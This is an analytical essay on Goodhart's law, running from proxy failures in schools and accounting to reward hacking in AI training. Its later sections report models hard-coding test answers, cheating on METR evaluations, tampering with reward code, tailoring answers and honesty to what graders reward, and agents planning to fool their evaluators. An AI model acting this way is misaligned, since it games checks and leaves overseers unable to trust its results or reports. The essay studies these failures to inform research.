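
The journal published John and colleagues' paper with twenty commentaries, several of which dispute the conditions. Moldoveanu argued that proxies fail because agents know more about their task than regulators do. John and colleagues replied that this is often the cause but doesn't have to be, since selection can act on agents that know nothing at all. Kapeller and co-authors objected, more basically, that optimisation is only one way a proxy can fail.

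John and colleagues accept this objection and distinguish two kinds of proxy failure. In *closed* proxy failure, a proxy gets worse because somebody or something is optimising it. In *open* proxy failure, the proxy is poor for reasons outside that process. Their original definition covered only the closed kind. The distinction matters to them because relying more on a proxy may help in an open failure but usually makes a closed one worse.

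John and colleagues apply the distinction between open and closed failures to hiring quotas, which are a proxy for ending discrimination. The commentator Szocik objected that quotas in some Western institutions do nothing for millions of women elsewhere. John and colleagues classify this as an open failure, and point out that this is a reason to use quotas more widely. But if quotas cause a backlash, or make people feel the problem is solved, the failure is closed and stricter quotas could make it worse.

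Whether a failure is open or closed can depend on how much of the system one includes. Higgins and co-authors criticised psychologists for relying on test scores without enough evidence that the scores measure the intended trait. If the scores fail only because the trait is hard to observe, the failure is open. But if researchers compete for space in journals, and studies with simple scores are easier to publish, then competition favours poor tests and the failure is closed. Before blaming drift, it therefore helps to check for an earlier process that favours whatever raises the measure.

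They also reconsider Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds, and regard the regressional and extremal kinds as errors of inference. They claim that anyone who acts on the faulty inference "causes the measure to become a worse measure". This seems wrong when the action is a simple choice. When the authority expands its top-scoring school, the other forty-nine schools' scores remain as informative as before.

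### Measures that change behaviour without a reward

The first condition may be almost impossible to avoid in a competitive society. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, Braganza (2022) claims that any proxy measure in a competitive social system becomes a target for those competing. A stricter test of the condition would involve people who gain nothing from a high score.

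Accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler coined the term *surrogation* for a manager's tendency to treat a measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy. For example, a manager whose job is to make customers happier may come to regard the customer survey score as the happiness itself. In experiments published in 2012, they found that managers did this even when the choice that maximised the measure worked against the strategy.

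Paying managers by the measure increased the effect, but removing that incentive did not end it. The effect also persisted when the researchers changed the incentives so that maximising the measure meant giving up money, which greed alone can't explain. Paying managers by several measures of the strategy instead of one reduced the increase that pay caused.

Paul Black, Thomas Meservy, Tayler and Jeffrey Williams later found that merely giving managers a measure could be enough to make them surrogate, even if they knew that it mattered no more for their pay than any other. According to Choi, Hecht and Tayler, surrogation happens because people replace a question that is hard to think about with an easier one, usually without noticing. A concrete score is easier to think about than an abstract strategy. In a follow-up study, managers who had helped to choose the strategy surrogated less, but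 those who had only taken part in discussing it did not.

Jeremiah Bentley, another accounting researcher, found that part of the effect of pay comes from people first bending their decisions towards the measure that earns them money, and only then coming to believe that the measure drives the outcome. Letting them explain their decisions in words reduced both effects.

Surrogation shows that a measure can become a target without anyone setting it as one. This fits John and colleagues' account, in which pressure arises whenever their two conditions hold but may also have other causes. Surrogation still involves optimisation, which happens in the managers' own decisions when they choose whatever raises the measure. The experiments show that a Goodhart failure can occur without a reward.

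*Performative prediction* is a better candidate for a failure where nobody pursues the measure. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt coined the term in 2020 for predictions that influence the outcomes they are supposed to predict. In their framework, each model produces its own distribution of outcomes because people react to its predictions. A model that fits the old data perfectly can therefore fail once somebody publishes its predictions.

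Suppose 600 people visit an outdoor pool on a typical summer Saturday, and the town starts publishing forecasts of the crowd. For every two visitors in the forecast, one person stays at home. The first forecast, based on past figures, is 600, and 300 people come. The town corrects its forecast to 300, and 450 people come. It then forecasts 450, and 375 come. If the town keeps correcting its forecast this way, the forecasts settle at 400, and 400 people come. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable* because it is the best fit to the outcomes it produces.

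If people reacted three times as strongly, the forecasts would never settle. A forecast of 600 would empty the pool, so the next forecast would be zero, which would bring back all 600 visitors. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated correction converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. In this example, changing the forecast by one visitor must change the actual number by less than one.

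Nobody at the pool is trying to raise or lower the forecast. The visitors want an uncrowded swim and the town wants to be accurate. The outcome still depends on the measure, since swapping the forecasts for Saturday and Sunday would change both crowds. But a high forecast makes a large crowd less likely, so there is no pressure towards high scores. Optimisation pressure requires both that the outcome depends on the measure and that this dependence favours outcomes that score high. The pool's old attendance figures stopped being a good guide because of feedback alone.

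Pressure can return if the forecaster looks for the forecast that will be most accurate after people react to it. Suppose depositors withdraw their money from a bank when they expect it to fail and leave it there when they expect it to survive. Either forecast will come true, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank. Selecting for accuracy could even favour failure if the forecaster could predict the date of a failure more exactly than the profits of a surviving bank.

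The Lucas critique belongs with these cases of feedback. Suppose that in the past, unemployment fell whenever prices rose unexpectedly fast, because firms mistook the higher prices for higher demand. If the government now keeps inflation high to reduce unemployment, firms come to expect it and stop making the mistake. The firms are not trying to affect the inflation figure, and John and colleagues note that what looks like "gaming" in such cases can be a rational response to a new policy. The relation would also break down if the government had raised inflation for another reason, such as paying for a war.

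### Ordinary error or Goodhart failure

On the strict view, Goodhart's law requires optimisation, and the other cases already have suitable names. The wet year is an error of extrapolation, the paper test is out of date, and the pool is a case of feedback. This view follows from Manheim and Garrabrant's definition and from John and colleagues' original one. It has the advantage of keeping the law informative, since explaining that old measurements can become inaccurate doesn't require a special law.

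On the wide view, these are Goodhart failures without an optimiser. Mateusz traces all such failures to mistaken beliefs about cause and effect, which arise in three ways. People may have been wrong from the start, the world may have changed since they learned the relation, or their own action may have changed it. The last two cover the paper test and the windmills that slow the wind. This view has the advantage of drawing attention to the same weakness in each case, that people relied on a relation without knowing what kept it in place.

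The wide view is hard to limit, and if it counts every false belief about the world as a Goodhart failure, the term adds nothing to "mistake". Mateusz's examples include astronomers before Kepler, who wrongly thought that planets moved in circles at constant speed. The astronomers were not trying to move the planets, so the example doesn't fit the post's own definition, which requires an intervention.

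Selection, drift, intervention and feedback can each break the relation between a proxy and a goal, even when nobody optimises the proxy. Drift has no particular endpoint, and can make a test too harsh as easily as too generous. Optimisation pushes the errors in one direction, because pressure to raise scores favours errors that raise them. When somebody corrects one such error, the pressure favours another.

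The choice of verdict affects how people test for the problem. John_Maxwell proposes a contest that treats drift and optimisation together. A program receives examples of how good various options are, then picks one and loses points according to how far it falls short of the true best. The organisers can add noise to the examples or restrict the choice to a region with hardly any examples. The contest would help people build programs that choose well in unfamiliar conditions, but it wouldn't show how a measure holds up when teachers or firms learn to exploit it.

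The diagnosis matters even more for choosing a remedy. Suppose that after five years the authority carefully assesses the reading of a sample of children, one by one. It finds that test scores overstate reading by nine months in schools where pay depends on the test, and by two months in otherwise similar schools without the pay scheme. Drift probably accounts for about two of the nine months and the pay scheme for the other seven.

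If the authority attributes all nine months to drift, it will buy a new test but keep the pay scheme, and teachers will learn to prepare children for the new test. If it attributes them all to the pay scheme, it will end the scheme but keep an outdated test. The experiments on surrogation suggest that teachers who see the scores may aim at them even without extra pay, so to measure drift alone, the authority would need some schools where teachers never see the results.

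## A specification used as a training signal

Teachers may start aiming at a test score simply because they see it, but the tutoring program in the reading example may never receive its score. Engineers use the scores to adjust the program, then give the finished version to schools. Goodhart's law can still apply to the program even if nothing inside it refers to the score.

### How reward changes a program

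In *policy-gradient* training, a common kind of reinforcement learning, a program has a probability for each action it could take in a given situation. Training repeats three steps many times.

1. The program picks an action at random according to those probabilities.
2. An *evaluator*, which can be a person, a program or another model, gives the result a reward.
3. A formula adjusts the program's settings so that the action becomes more likely if the reward was better than usual, and less likely if it was worse.

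In the simplest version, each setting θ changes by

η × (*R* − *b*) × (the slope of log π(*a*) with respect to θ)

where *R* is the reward, *b* is the average reward so far, π(*a*) is the probability the program gave to the action *a* that it took, and η controls the size of the step.

Suppose a child stumbles over a word. The program teaches the sound with probability 90% or drills a common test question with probability 10%. Teaching adds 1 point to the test score and drilling adds 3, so the average reward is 1.2. If the program drills, the reward is 1.8 above average. With one setting per action and η = 0.1, the chance of drilling next time rises from 10% to about 13%. If the program teaches, the reward is 0.2 below average and the probabilities hardly change. Over many lessons, the program comes to drill much more often than it teaches.

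Training applies the reward only after the program has acted. The program doesn't have to receive the reward as an input, predict it or represent it. The reward for an action has no effect until the program tries that action. If drilling had started with a probability of one in a million, the program would have had only a 1% chance of trying it in 10,000 lessons.

### Turner's argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, starts from this mechanism and argues that systems trained by reward will probably not end up pursuing reward. By pursuing reward, he means reliably preferring to get the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. This is usually called *reward seeking*, or acting to raise the reward signal itself, whether or not the task gets done.

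Turner's basic premise is that a reward changes the program that receives it and does not state a goal, which would rank outcomes as better or worse. He suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like something pleasant, with "cognition-updater".

He then argues that the change mostly strengthens what the program was already doing. Suppose somebody trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Training would strengthen thoughts about the button only if such thoughts had already helped to produce the action.

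The robot might later work out what the button does, but on Turner's account it already cares about putting rubbish away by then. If it pressed the button itself, it would become a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor, so it has a reason not to.

Some textbook theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, because they require the system to explore far too thoroughly. For example, a robot that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself.

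Training that selects for high reward need not produce systems that want high reward, because it also selects for whatever goes along with reward. Turner argues that if selecting for something were enough to make it a system's aim, evolution would have produced animals whose main aim is to leave as many descendants as possible, and it did not. If a maze gives a reward only at the exit, and the exit is the only red object, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the exit and reaching red objects.

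Turner's argument is about what is likely. He grants that some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expects trained systems to have some weaker motivation of this kind. He also limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world.

In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system that understands the world well would get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour systems that do this. Lukas Finnveden added that even small differences between the reward and the task could have this effect. If people rate a system's answers, for example, it can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer they will rate highest. Steve Byrnes replied that a slight advantage might not be decisive, because other features of the training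 method can favour a policy with a slightly lower reward.

Much of the disagreement depends on how closely the reward matches the task during training. In the maze, a system that seeks the reward and one that seeks the exit do equally well, so selection can't favour either. With human raters, the reward and the task usually differ a little, so Christiano's argument is stronger.

### The optimiser outside the program

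Even if Turner is right, a flawed reward can still produce flawed behaviour. Suppose that teaching a sound improves the child's reading by 1 unit and drilling a test question doesn't improve it. Before training, the tutoring program drills 10% of the time, so the average lesson adds 1.2 points to the score and 0.9 units to reading. After training, it drills 99% of the time, and the average lesson adds 2.98 points to the score and 0.01 units to reading. This is a severe Goodhart failure, even though the program has never represented the score or wanted anything.

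The optimising process here is the training. Had drilled questions earned no marks, it would have made drilling rarer.

Turner recommends that researchers stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and instead study what kinds of thinking different rewards produce. Studying this is clearly important, but improving the reward is one of the main ways developers can change what training produces. In this example, a better test would have been enough to prevent the failure.

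The people who build these systems also treat reward as a target. Capabilities researchers compare algorithms, settings and whole training runs, and keep the ones that score well. Suppose a company trains ten tutoring programs and only one discovers drilling. That program will probably have the highest score, so the company will release it. Turner doubts that such human selection is strong enough to produce systems that care about reward, but the company can pick the wrong program even if that program doesn't care about reward.

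### Systems that do use reward

Critics of Turner's essay object that it covers too few kinds of training. Some systems explicitly search for high reward. Best-of-*n* sampling, for example, generates *n* outputs and selects the one with the highest reward. Turner agrees that reward is the target when most of the optimisation comes from this kind of search.

Policy-gradient training can also produce a program that adapts to reward on its own. If only the left lever of a two-lever machine pays out, a simple network learns to pull that lever. If someone stops the training and makes the right lever pay instead, the network keeps pulling the left one. But a network with a memory can learn to switch levers after a few failures if engineers feed it a record of its past payouts and change which lever pays many times during training. It will still switch after the engineers stop adjusting its settings.

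The example shows that the training method alone doesn't determine how a finished system uses reward. It is less clear whether the second network is a reward seeker. Turner's definition depends on a choice between the task and the reward, and this network never faces that choice because its whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward.

### Search by small steps

The results on noisy measures mostly described a process that looks at many options and keeps the ones with high scores. Training usually works by *gradient descent*, which makes small changes in whatever direction improves the score fastest. Researchers have asked whether this makes Goodhart failures milder or worse. One way to test this is to take options with equal proxy scores, some found by random sampling and others by gradient descent, and compare how well they do on the goal.

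Two researchers used small neural networks to compare random sampling with optimisation in small steps. One network served as the goal, and they fitted a second network, the proxy, to its values at 50 points. They sampled a million points at random, then moved the same points uphill on the proxy in 50 small steps. At equal proxy scores, the points found by small steps did worse on the goal than the randomly sampled points. When the researchers fitted the proxy to the goal's slopes instead of its values, the points found by small steps did better.

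A process that follows slopes therefore seems to need a proxy with accurate slopes. This toy experiment moved points around on a fixed function, whereas training changes a program's behaviour. Small steps are also unlikely to reach a rare, isolated error unless the slopes around it lead there, although a random search would find one if it ran for long enough.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

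In experiments in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training against a reward model eventually lowers the true objective. Asking people to judge every answer would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true objective. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one and optimised language models against the smaller ones.

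Two simple formulas fitted its rise and fall well. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in the true score is

- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling
- *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α is how fast the true score improves at the start and β is how quickly the errors catch up.

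With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score under best-of-*n* peaks at a gain of 1.25 when *d* is 2.5. That is a divergence of 6.25 nats, reached by picking the best of about 1,400 answers. By the formula, the whole gain disappears at 25 nats, but reaching that would take about 200 billion answers per question. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak comes at about 7.4 nats and the gain disappears at about 55. In practice, reinforcement learning is more likely to go past the peak, because it needs much less computation to reach large divergences.

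Larger reward models and more training data improved the results. A developer can therefore ask whether to collect more judgements or optimise less. The number of judgements and the amount of optimisation are the two budgets in the 2026 successor, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

These curves support the view that training can over-optimise a signal that the trained system doesn't pursue. Best-of-*n* leaves the language model unchanged, so it can't have made the model pursue reward, yet the true score still fell when selection was heavy.

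### Specification gaming and reward seeking

In 2025 language models often cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing code that recognised the tests and returned the expected answers. Many people took this as evidence against Turner. He has since replied that "reward hacking", the usual name for such behaviour, covers two different things, reward seeking and *specification gaming*. Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a specification in a way its author did not intend.

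A program that hard-codes the expected answers to a set of tests is gaming the specification. It may do this only because training rewarded the trick. A reward seeker would instead care about the reward calculated from the tests, and might overwrite it directly if it could. Turner says that nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, which his essay was not about.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly distinguishes reward hacking, such as hard-coding the answers to faulty tests, from motivations that concern selection itself. It also distinguishes between those motivations. One system might care only about the rewards that follow from its current action, while another might want influence after its release and be willing to give up reward to get it. The two could behave identically for most of their training.

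The difference between gaming and seeking shows when the evaluation changes. If the authority replaces its written test with an oral one, a tutoring program that learned to drill written questions will keep drilling them until somebody retrains it. A program that seeks high scores will look for whatever works on the oral test, and it may also try to influence the examiner.

Turner argues that trained systems mostly don't pursue the signal itself. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model on increasingly serious kinds of gaming, then gave it the chance to edit the code that computed its reward. The model did so in well under 1% of trials, which fits his view. But nobody had trained it to edit its reward, so the few cases also suggest that training on gaming can occasionally lead to tampering.

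Turner now thinks reward seeking is more likely than he used to, though he still expects it not to arise spontaneously. In 2022 he assumed that a system would learn about reward only late in its training, after it had acquired other values. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He also worries that a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems want reward, and may come to act on it because it identifies itself as one.

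He says he would be proved wrong if somebody published a system that, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks, chose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. The system would have to learn this through ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples telling it to maximise reward. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. He also predicts that the behaviour won't come from the training process alone. Researchers could refute this by reproducing the result in a model trained without any text about AI, or by showing in some other way that the model wasn't imitating a stereotype.

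The requirement about influencing the signal makes these predictions easier to satisfy than the essay's main claim. A system that always did what the evaluator rewarded and ignored the user's request would be a reward seeker by the essay's definition, but it wouldn't refute the prediction if it did this openly and never tampered with anything.

### Evidence from current models

Specification gaming is now common enough to interfere with measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.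 The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measure of the model's abilities. The time horizon is a proxy, and the same runs supported estimates that differed by a factor of more than twenty.

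The cheating doesn't show what the model was trying to achieve. Training had ended, so a higher score could no longer change the model's parameters. The model may have been repeating tricks that training had rewarded, or trying to satisfy an evaluator it believed was there. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which would be true under either explanation.

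A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it is pursuing reward. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what it has read about AI systems. Researchers therefore need to change what the model believes about the evaluator and see whether its behaviour changes.

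In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. In the texts for one copy, evaluators reward a certain style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The texts for the other copy reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used the first style. They call the difference between the two rates the *grader gap*.

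Suppose the copy that believes evaluators like the first style uses it 70% of the time, and the other copy uses it 40%. The gap is 30 points towards the evaluators' preference. A model that followed the leadership's preference instead would have a negative gap. If the articles had only made one style more familiar, both copies would have used it more and the gap would have stayed near zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. The gap stayed small and fairly flat when the articles did not involve the evaluator, such as when they set users against the leadership. So the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

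The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, where a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The late version's choice to keep or break its promise depended much more on what it believed evaluators rewarded than the early version's did. A model like this could look honest in any test where it expects honesty to earn a reward.

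This evidence is limited because the models came from partway through a training run, before any safety training, and people never used them in that form. The definition of reward seeking is also broader than Turner's, because it includes a model that satisfies the evaluator only to protect some other aim. But in one published example, a user asks a late version for a random odd number, stray text indicates that an evaluator rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. That is close to choosing the reward over the task, although one example can't show how reliably a model makes that choice.

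The method also gave plausible results on models with a known history. Redwood Research had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to game its tests, and this raised its grader gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a second model that had learned to game less strongly. Højmark and colleagues stress that gaming doesn't imply reward seeking, or the reverse, since a model can learn to skip difficult tests without considering who rewards it. In practice, though, extensive training in gaming seems to encourage reward seeking too.

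Other studies report similar findings. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied models that reason about how a task is graded or supervised. According to OpenAI's account of the work, such reasoning increased during capabilities-focused training in o3 and newer models, in games as well as in tests of ability and alignment. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that OpenAI agents in a security test took an interest in its scorer in order to get cheated answers accepted.

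### How far the distinction protects

Using a specification only as a training signal does avoid one kind of failure, because the finished system doesn't search for new flaws in it. If the authority introduces a test with a serious loophole after training, a program that only learned to drill will not look for it and has no reason to interfere with the marking. This protection matters most for capable systems, which could find flaws that nobody came across during training.

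Using a specification as a training signal does not fix the flaws that training has already rewarded, or make the system do what the specification describes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that trained models almost never fully satisfy their objective, for three reasons. The model may be unable to represent the best solution, the training examples may be unrepresentative, and the search may stop before it finds the best settings. An image classifier trained on unrepresentative examples, mostly of insects on leaves, may fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background.

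*Take Goodhart Seriously* treats all three as reasons to expect more trouble when the objective is also flawed. This seems right for unrepresentative examples, which can teach a model the wrong thing altogether. But stopping the search early can help. If the true score peaks partway through training, a model that falls short of its objective may serve the goal better than one that achieves it.

Developers also can't guarantee that a specification remains only a signal. They can keep the reward out of the program's inputs, but language models already have a concept of evaluators and can predict what they reward. The o3 results suggest that continued training can make a model more responsive to those predictions. Training against visible misbehaviour may not undo this, because a model could learn only that evaluators dislike seeing it. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour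 was so easy to notice, and says it could become more worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less.

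## Agents that seek high scores and agents that act on values

After training, an AI system may decide what to do by comparing plans. In 2022 Turner, partly with Garrett Baker, argued that two agents can judge plans in the same way but be affected very differently by errors in those judgements. The effect depends on whether the agent wants a certain outcome or wants its plan to get a high rating.

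An agent is *score-seeking* if its main or only aim is to find plans that some evaluator rates highly. It is *value-acting* if it aims at the outcome itself. A score-seeking agent doesn't have to tamper with a reward signal, and its evaluator may exist only in its own calculations. For example, it could look for the plan that Albert Einstein would rate highest after some thought, even though Einstein is dead.

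Turner compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first cares about working hard, while the second cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be working hard. At first they behave alike. But the mother is attracted to the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates plans that involve being near him, and as the second child gets to know her better, he spends more time at the gym. Years later, the second child works out that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard would raise her rating from the usual eight or nine to ten million, so he scribbles them. The first child would have no reason to do this, because he cares about working hard and not about her rating.

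### The diamond example

Suppose someone wants an agent to make diamonds. The agent estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce by simulating a panel of experts who think about the plan for 5,000 years and then write down a number. The panel is one of Turner's examples, and the figures below are invented.

| Plan | Panel's estimate | Diamonds it would really produce |
|---|---|---|
| Build a standard press | 100 | 95 |
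| Build an improved press | 120 | 110 |
| Carry out a long, strange series of steps | 10,000,000 | 0 |

The third plan gets its estimate because reading it confuses the experts, who stop early and write down a huge number.

A score-seeking agent only wants a high estimate, so it carries out the third plan even if it knows there will be no diamonds. A value-acting agent rejects the plan and builds the improved press if it understands why the estimate is so high. Otherwise, it may carry out the third plan too.

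Wanting diamonds doesn't protect an agent from errors it fails to notice. One commenter imagined the hard-working child reading about brain surgery and asking a friend to operate on him to improve his concentration, an operation that would kill him. Turner agreed that this could happen, but he claims that an agent that acts on its values makes such errors by accident and would prefer to avoid them, while an agent that seeks high scores has a reason to look for them.

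FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) takes a similar view of "helpers", AI systems that help to train or check another system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it has an incentive to, and less likely if its goal has little to do with the helper's output. But FAR AI also counts a training signal supplied by the helper as an incentive, and in that case the pressure comes from training, as it did with the tutoring program.

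### Whether a better evaluator would be enough

Turner is about 95% confident that people won't manage to train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent than the agent. By these estimates, trying to fix the problem by improving the panel until nothing fools it would probably fail.

He thinks simple goals don't make this any easier. Human values are hard to define, while almost everybody knows what it means to pick five flowers. But a very capable agent that wants a high rating for picking flowers can still search for a plan that confuses whoever gives the rating. The problem would then be that the agent works against its evaluator, whatever the goal.

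Another commenter pointed out that the claim doesn't hold for every evaluator. No plan can fool an evaluator that gives one point for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in an exactly described way, and nothing for any other plan. Turner accepted this and restricted his claim to evaluators that have to judge plans their designers couldn't have thought of themselves. Unfortunately, those are the plans people would most want from a very capable system.

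Turner argues that checking a plan stops being easier than inventing one when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs the plan to get past it. Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, suggested that a careful evaluator could spend the first 4,999 years slowly improving itself, and refuse to look at the plan if it still felt unsafe. Turner answered that the agent would find a way past it unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust.

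The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought Turner was demanding too much by requiring an evaluator to be right about every conceivable plan. He argued that it only has to be robust enough that this particular agent can't exploit its mistakes. It could also have access to much more than the finished plan, including the reasoning that led to it and the agent's whole training history. A good evaluator would give low ratings to any plan that involved searching for its weaknesses, and high ratings to plans for strengthening it.

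Another commenter objected that the evaluator must not only approve of such plans but also rate at least one of them above every plan that would fool it. If a plan to strengthen the panel gets an estimate of 1,000, a score-seeking agent still prefers the confusing plan, which gets ten million. Shah accepted this but didn't think it settled which design was better, since the process that gives a value-acting agent its values can also go wrong.

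### An agent that limits its own search

Turner wrote a dialogue with an imagined Yudkowsky to work out whether Goodhart's Curse must defeat every agent with imperfect values. He warned that the real Yudkowsky might not endorse the imagined one's lines, and later called his presentation somewhat confused.

Turner gives the example of his brother, whom he cares about in an ordinary, imperfect way. If every imperfection became disastrous under enough optimisation, a much cleverer Turner would create a future that his brother deeply regretted. Turner doesn't believe he would. He imagines being offered improvements to his own mind and finds that he would refuse any that he expected to harm his brother.

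The imagined Yudkowsky replies that the complicated machinery with which people care about their relatives evolved over many generations. Turner says this explains where the machinery came from, but not how it works or why the curse doesn't ruin the machinery. The imagined Yudkowsky then suggests that humans don't search hard enough for the curse to have its full effect. Turner finds this unsatisfying because nobody has explained what counts as searching hard enough.

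His own explanation is that an agent can choose how to search. He grants that if he rated a vast number of plans for improving himself, the highest-rated one might be worse than doing nothing. But he knows this, so he wouldn't choose a plan that way.

The diamond agents can make the same choice. Suppose that one plan in a million gets an absurdly high estimate but produces nothing, and that both agents know this. They can either consider 20 variations on a press or rate a trillion plans of every kind and choose the one with the highest estimate.

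| | 20 variations | A trillion plans |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of absurd plans | 0.00002 | 1,000,000 |
| Estimate for the winning plan | about 120 | at least 10,000,000 |
| Diamonds from the winning plan | about 110 | almost certainly none |

The value-acting agent considers the 20 variations and compares the diamonds, while the score-seeking agent rates the trillion plans and compares the estimates. Both know the same facts about the panel, but those facts lead the value-acting agent to search less and the score-seeking agent to search more.

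This shows that the curse doesn't automatically defeat an agent with imperfect judgement. But the agent must know that the panel can make mistakes. If it believed the panel never did, it would expect a trillion plans to include a superb press, and would search them all. Its judgement about how to search must also be better than its judgement about the strangest plans, which seems plausible but isn't guaranteed.

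The evidence from introspection is weaker, because nobody has yet become vastly more intelligent and then checked whether they kept their values. Turner concedes in a footnote that this may be hard for humans to do. Shah suspects that if people could edit their own brains, several would not be careful enough to avoid destroying themselves.

Wei Dai doubted that limiting the search would protect a capable agent for long, because people already search in the limited way Turner describes and some of them still talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. An AI system as capable as a whole society might need to think as much as that society does, and so might come across as many dangerous ideas. Turner replied that in most such cases other people had designed the ideas to win converts. Wei Dai responded that many of the ideas came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves.

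Turner raised his estimate of how common dangerous ideas are, but said this didn't affect his original point about agents that seek out errors. Wei Dai's objection was about a different risk and still stands. An agent that would much rather not be fooled can still be fooled fairly often if it has to think about enough new things.

They also disagreed about competition. Wei Dai feared that an agent that doesn't look for the best plan would lose to one that does. Turner thought the agent looking for the best plan would lose, because an agent that considers every possible plan has to spend effort defending its judgement against plans it didn't need to consider.

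### Whether every planner seeks a score

Several critics argued that the distinction between the two designs does not hold, because any useful planner must prefer some plans to others, which requires some kind of internal evaluation.

Turner agrees that planners evaluate plans, but he distinguishes evaluating a plan from wanting the evaluation to come out high. He compares somebody who plans a free afternoon in order to have fun with somebody who wants to find the plan that seems the most fun. The first person may ask how enjoyable each idea sounds and choose the best. The second would happily accept a plan that sounded enjoyable only because of a mistake.

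After this explanation, the critic withdrew the passage saying that any useful agent must optimise against an internal evaluator, but he was still unsure that he understood the term "score-seeking". He guessed that a score-seeking agent was simply a very powerful optimiser. Turner said that the term referred to the purpose of the optimisation, and that an agent could be good at achieving its goals without being score-seeking.

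Another commenter described the distinction in a way that Turner found nothing to disagree with. In one sense every planner has an evaluator, much as people do what they feel motivated to do. A score-seeking agent also includes this evaluator in its picture of the world, and its goal is for the evaluator to give a high score. The human equivalent is a hedonist who thinks about how to feel good about his thoughts, and most people aren't like that most of the time.

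Turner also sketched a value-acting planner in a short piece of code. It starts with a plan to do nothing and considers five possible changes at a time. It accepts a change if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds, and it stops when it can't find any more improvements.

To Shah, this looked like exactly what Turner had warned against, since the program keeps whatever raises its own estimate. Turner first answered that a score-seeking version would count the evaluator's predicted output instead of the predicted diamonds. He later added that the two versions would also think of different plans. A businessman and an animal welfare campaigner have learned from their pasts to come up with different ideas, not just to rate the same ideas differently. Similarly, an agent with a history of success at raising an evaluator's output would readily think of studying how the evaluator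 works, while one with a history of making diamonds would mostly think about diamonds.

Shah agreed that this was probably true. But he said that if the agents differ because of their histories, anyone who claims that one is safer has to show how it would get the right history, and Turner's comparison had left this out.

Turner and Shah didn't resolve this. Turner admitted that he could give examples of the distinction but no satisfactory definition. Shah said that without a definition he couldn't tell whether he rejected Turner's claim that score-seeking agents are dangerous or his claim that particular proposals would produce them. The examples seem to show a real difference, at least for agents that can think about their own evaluator. It is much less clear what the difference would be for a simple planner like the one in the code, which never considers its own judgement.

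### When the values themselves are wrong

Byrnes objected that Turner's case was mainly against simple evaluators that nobody updates and that have to judge an enormous range of plans. He also thought Turner had made the value-acting design look harmonious by leaving out the programmer.

Suppose Byrnes wants diamonds and builds an agent that values diamonds, but he and the agent understand the word differently. The agent may find something that counts as a diamond by its own definition but not by his. Byrnes would then think the agent was exploiting a loophole, while the agent, which has no internal conflict, would think it had found a clever new way to make lots of diamonds.

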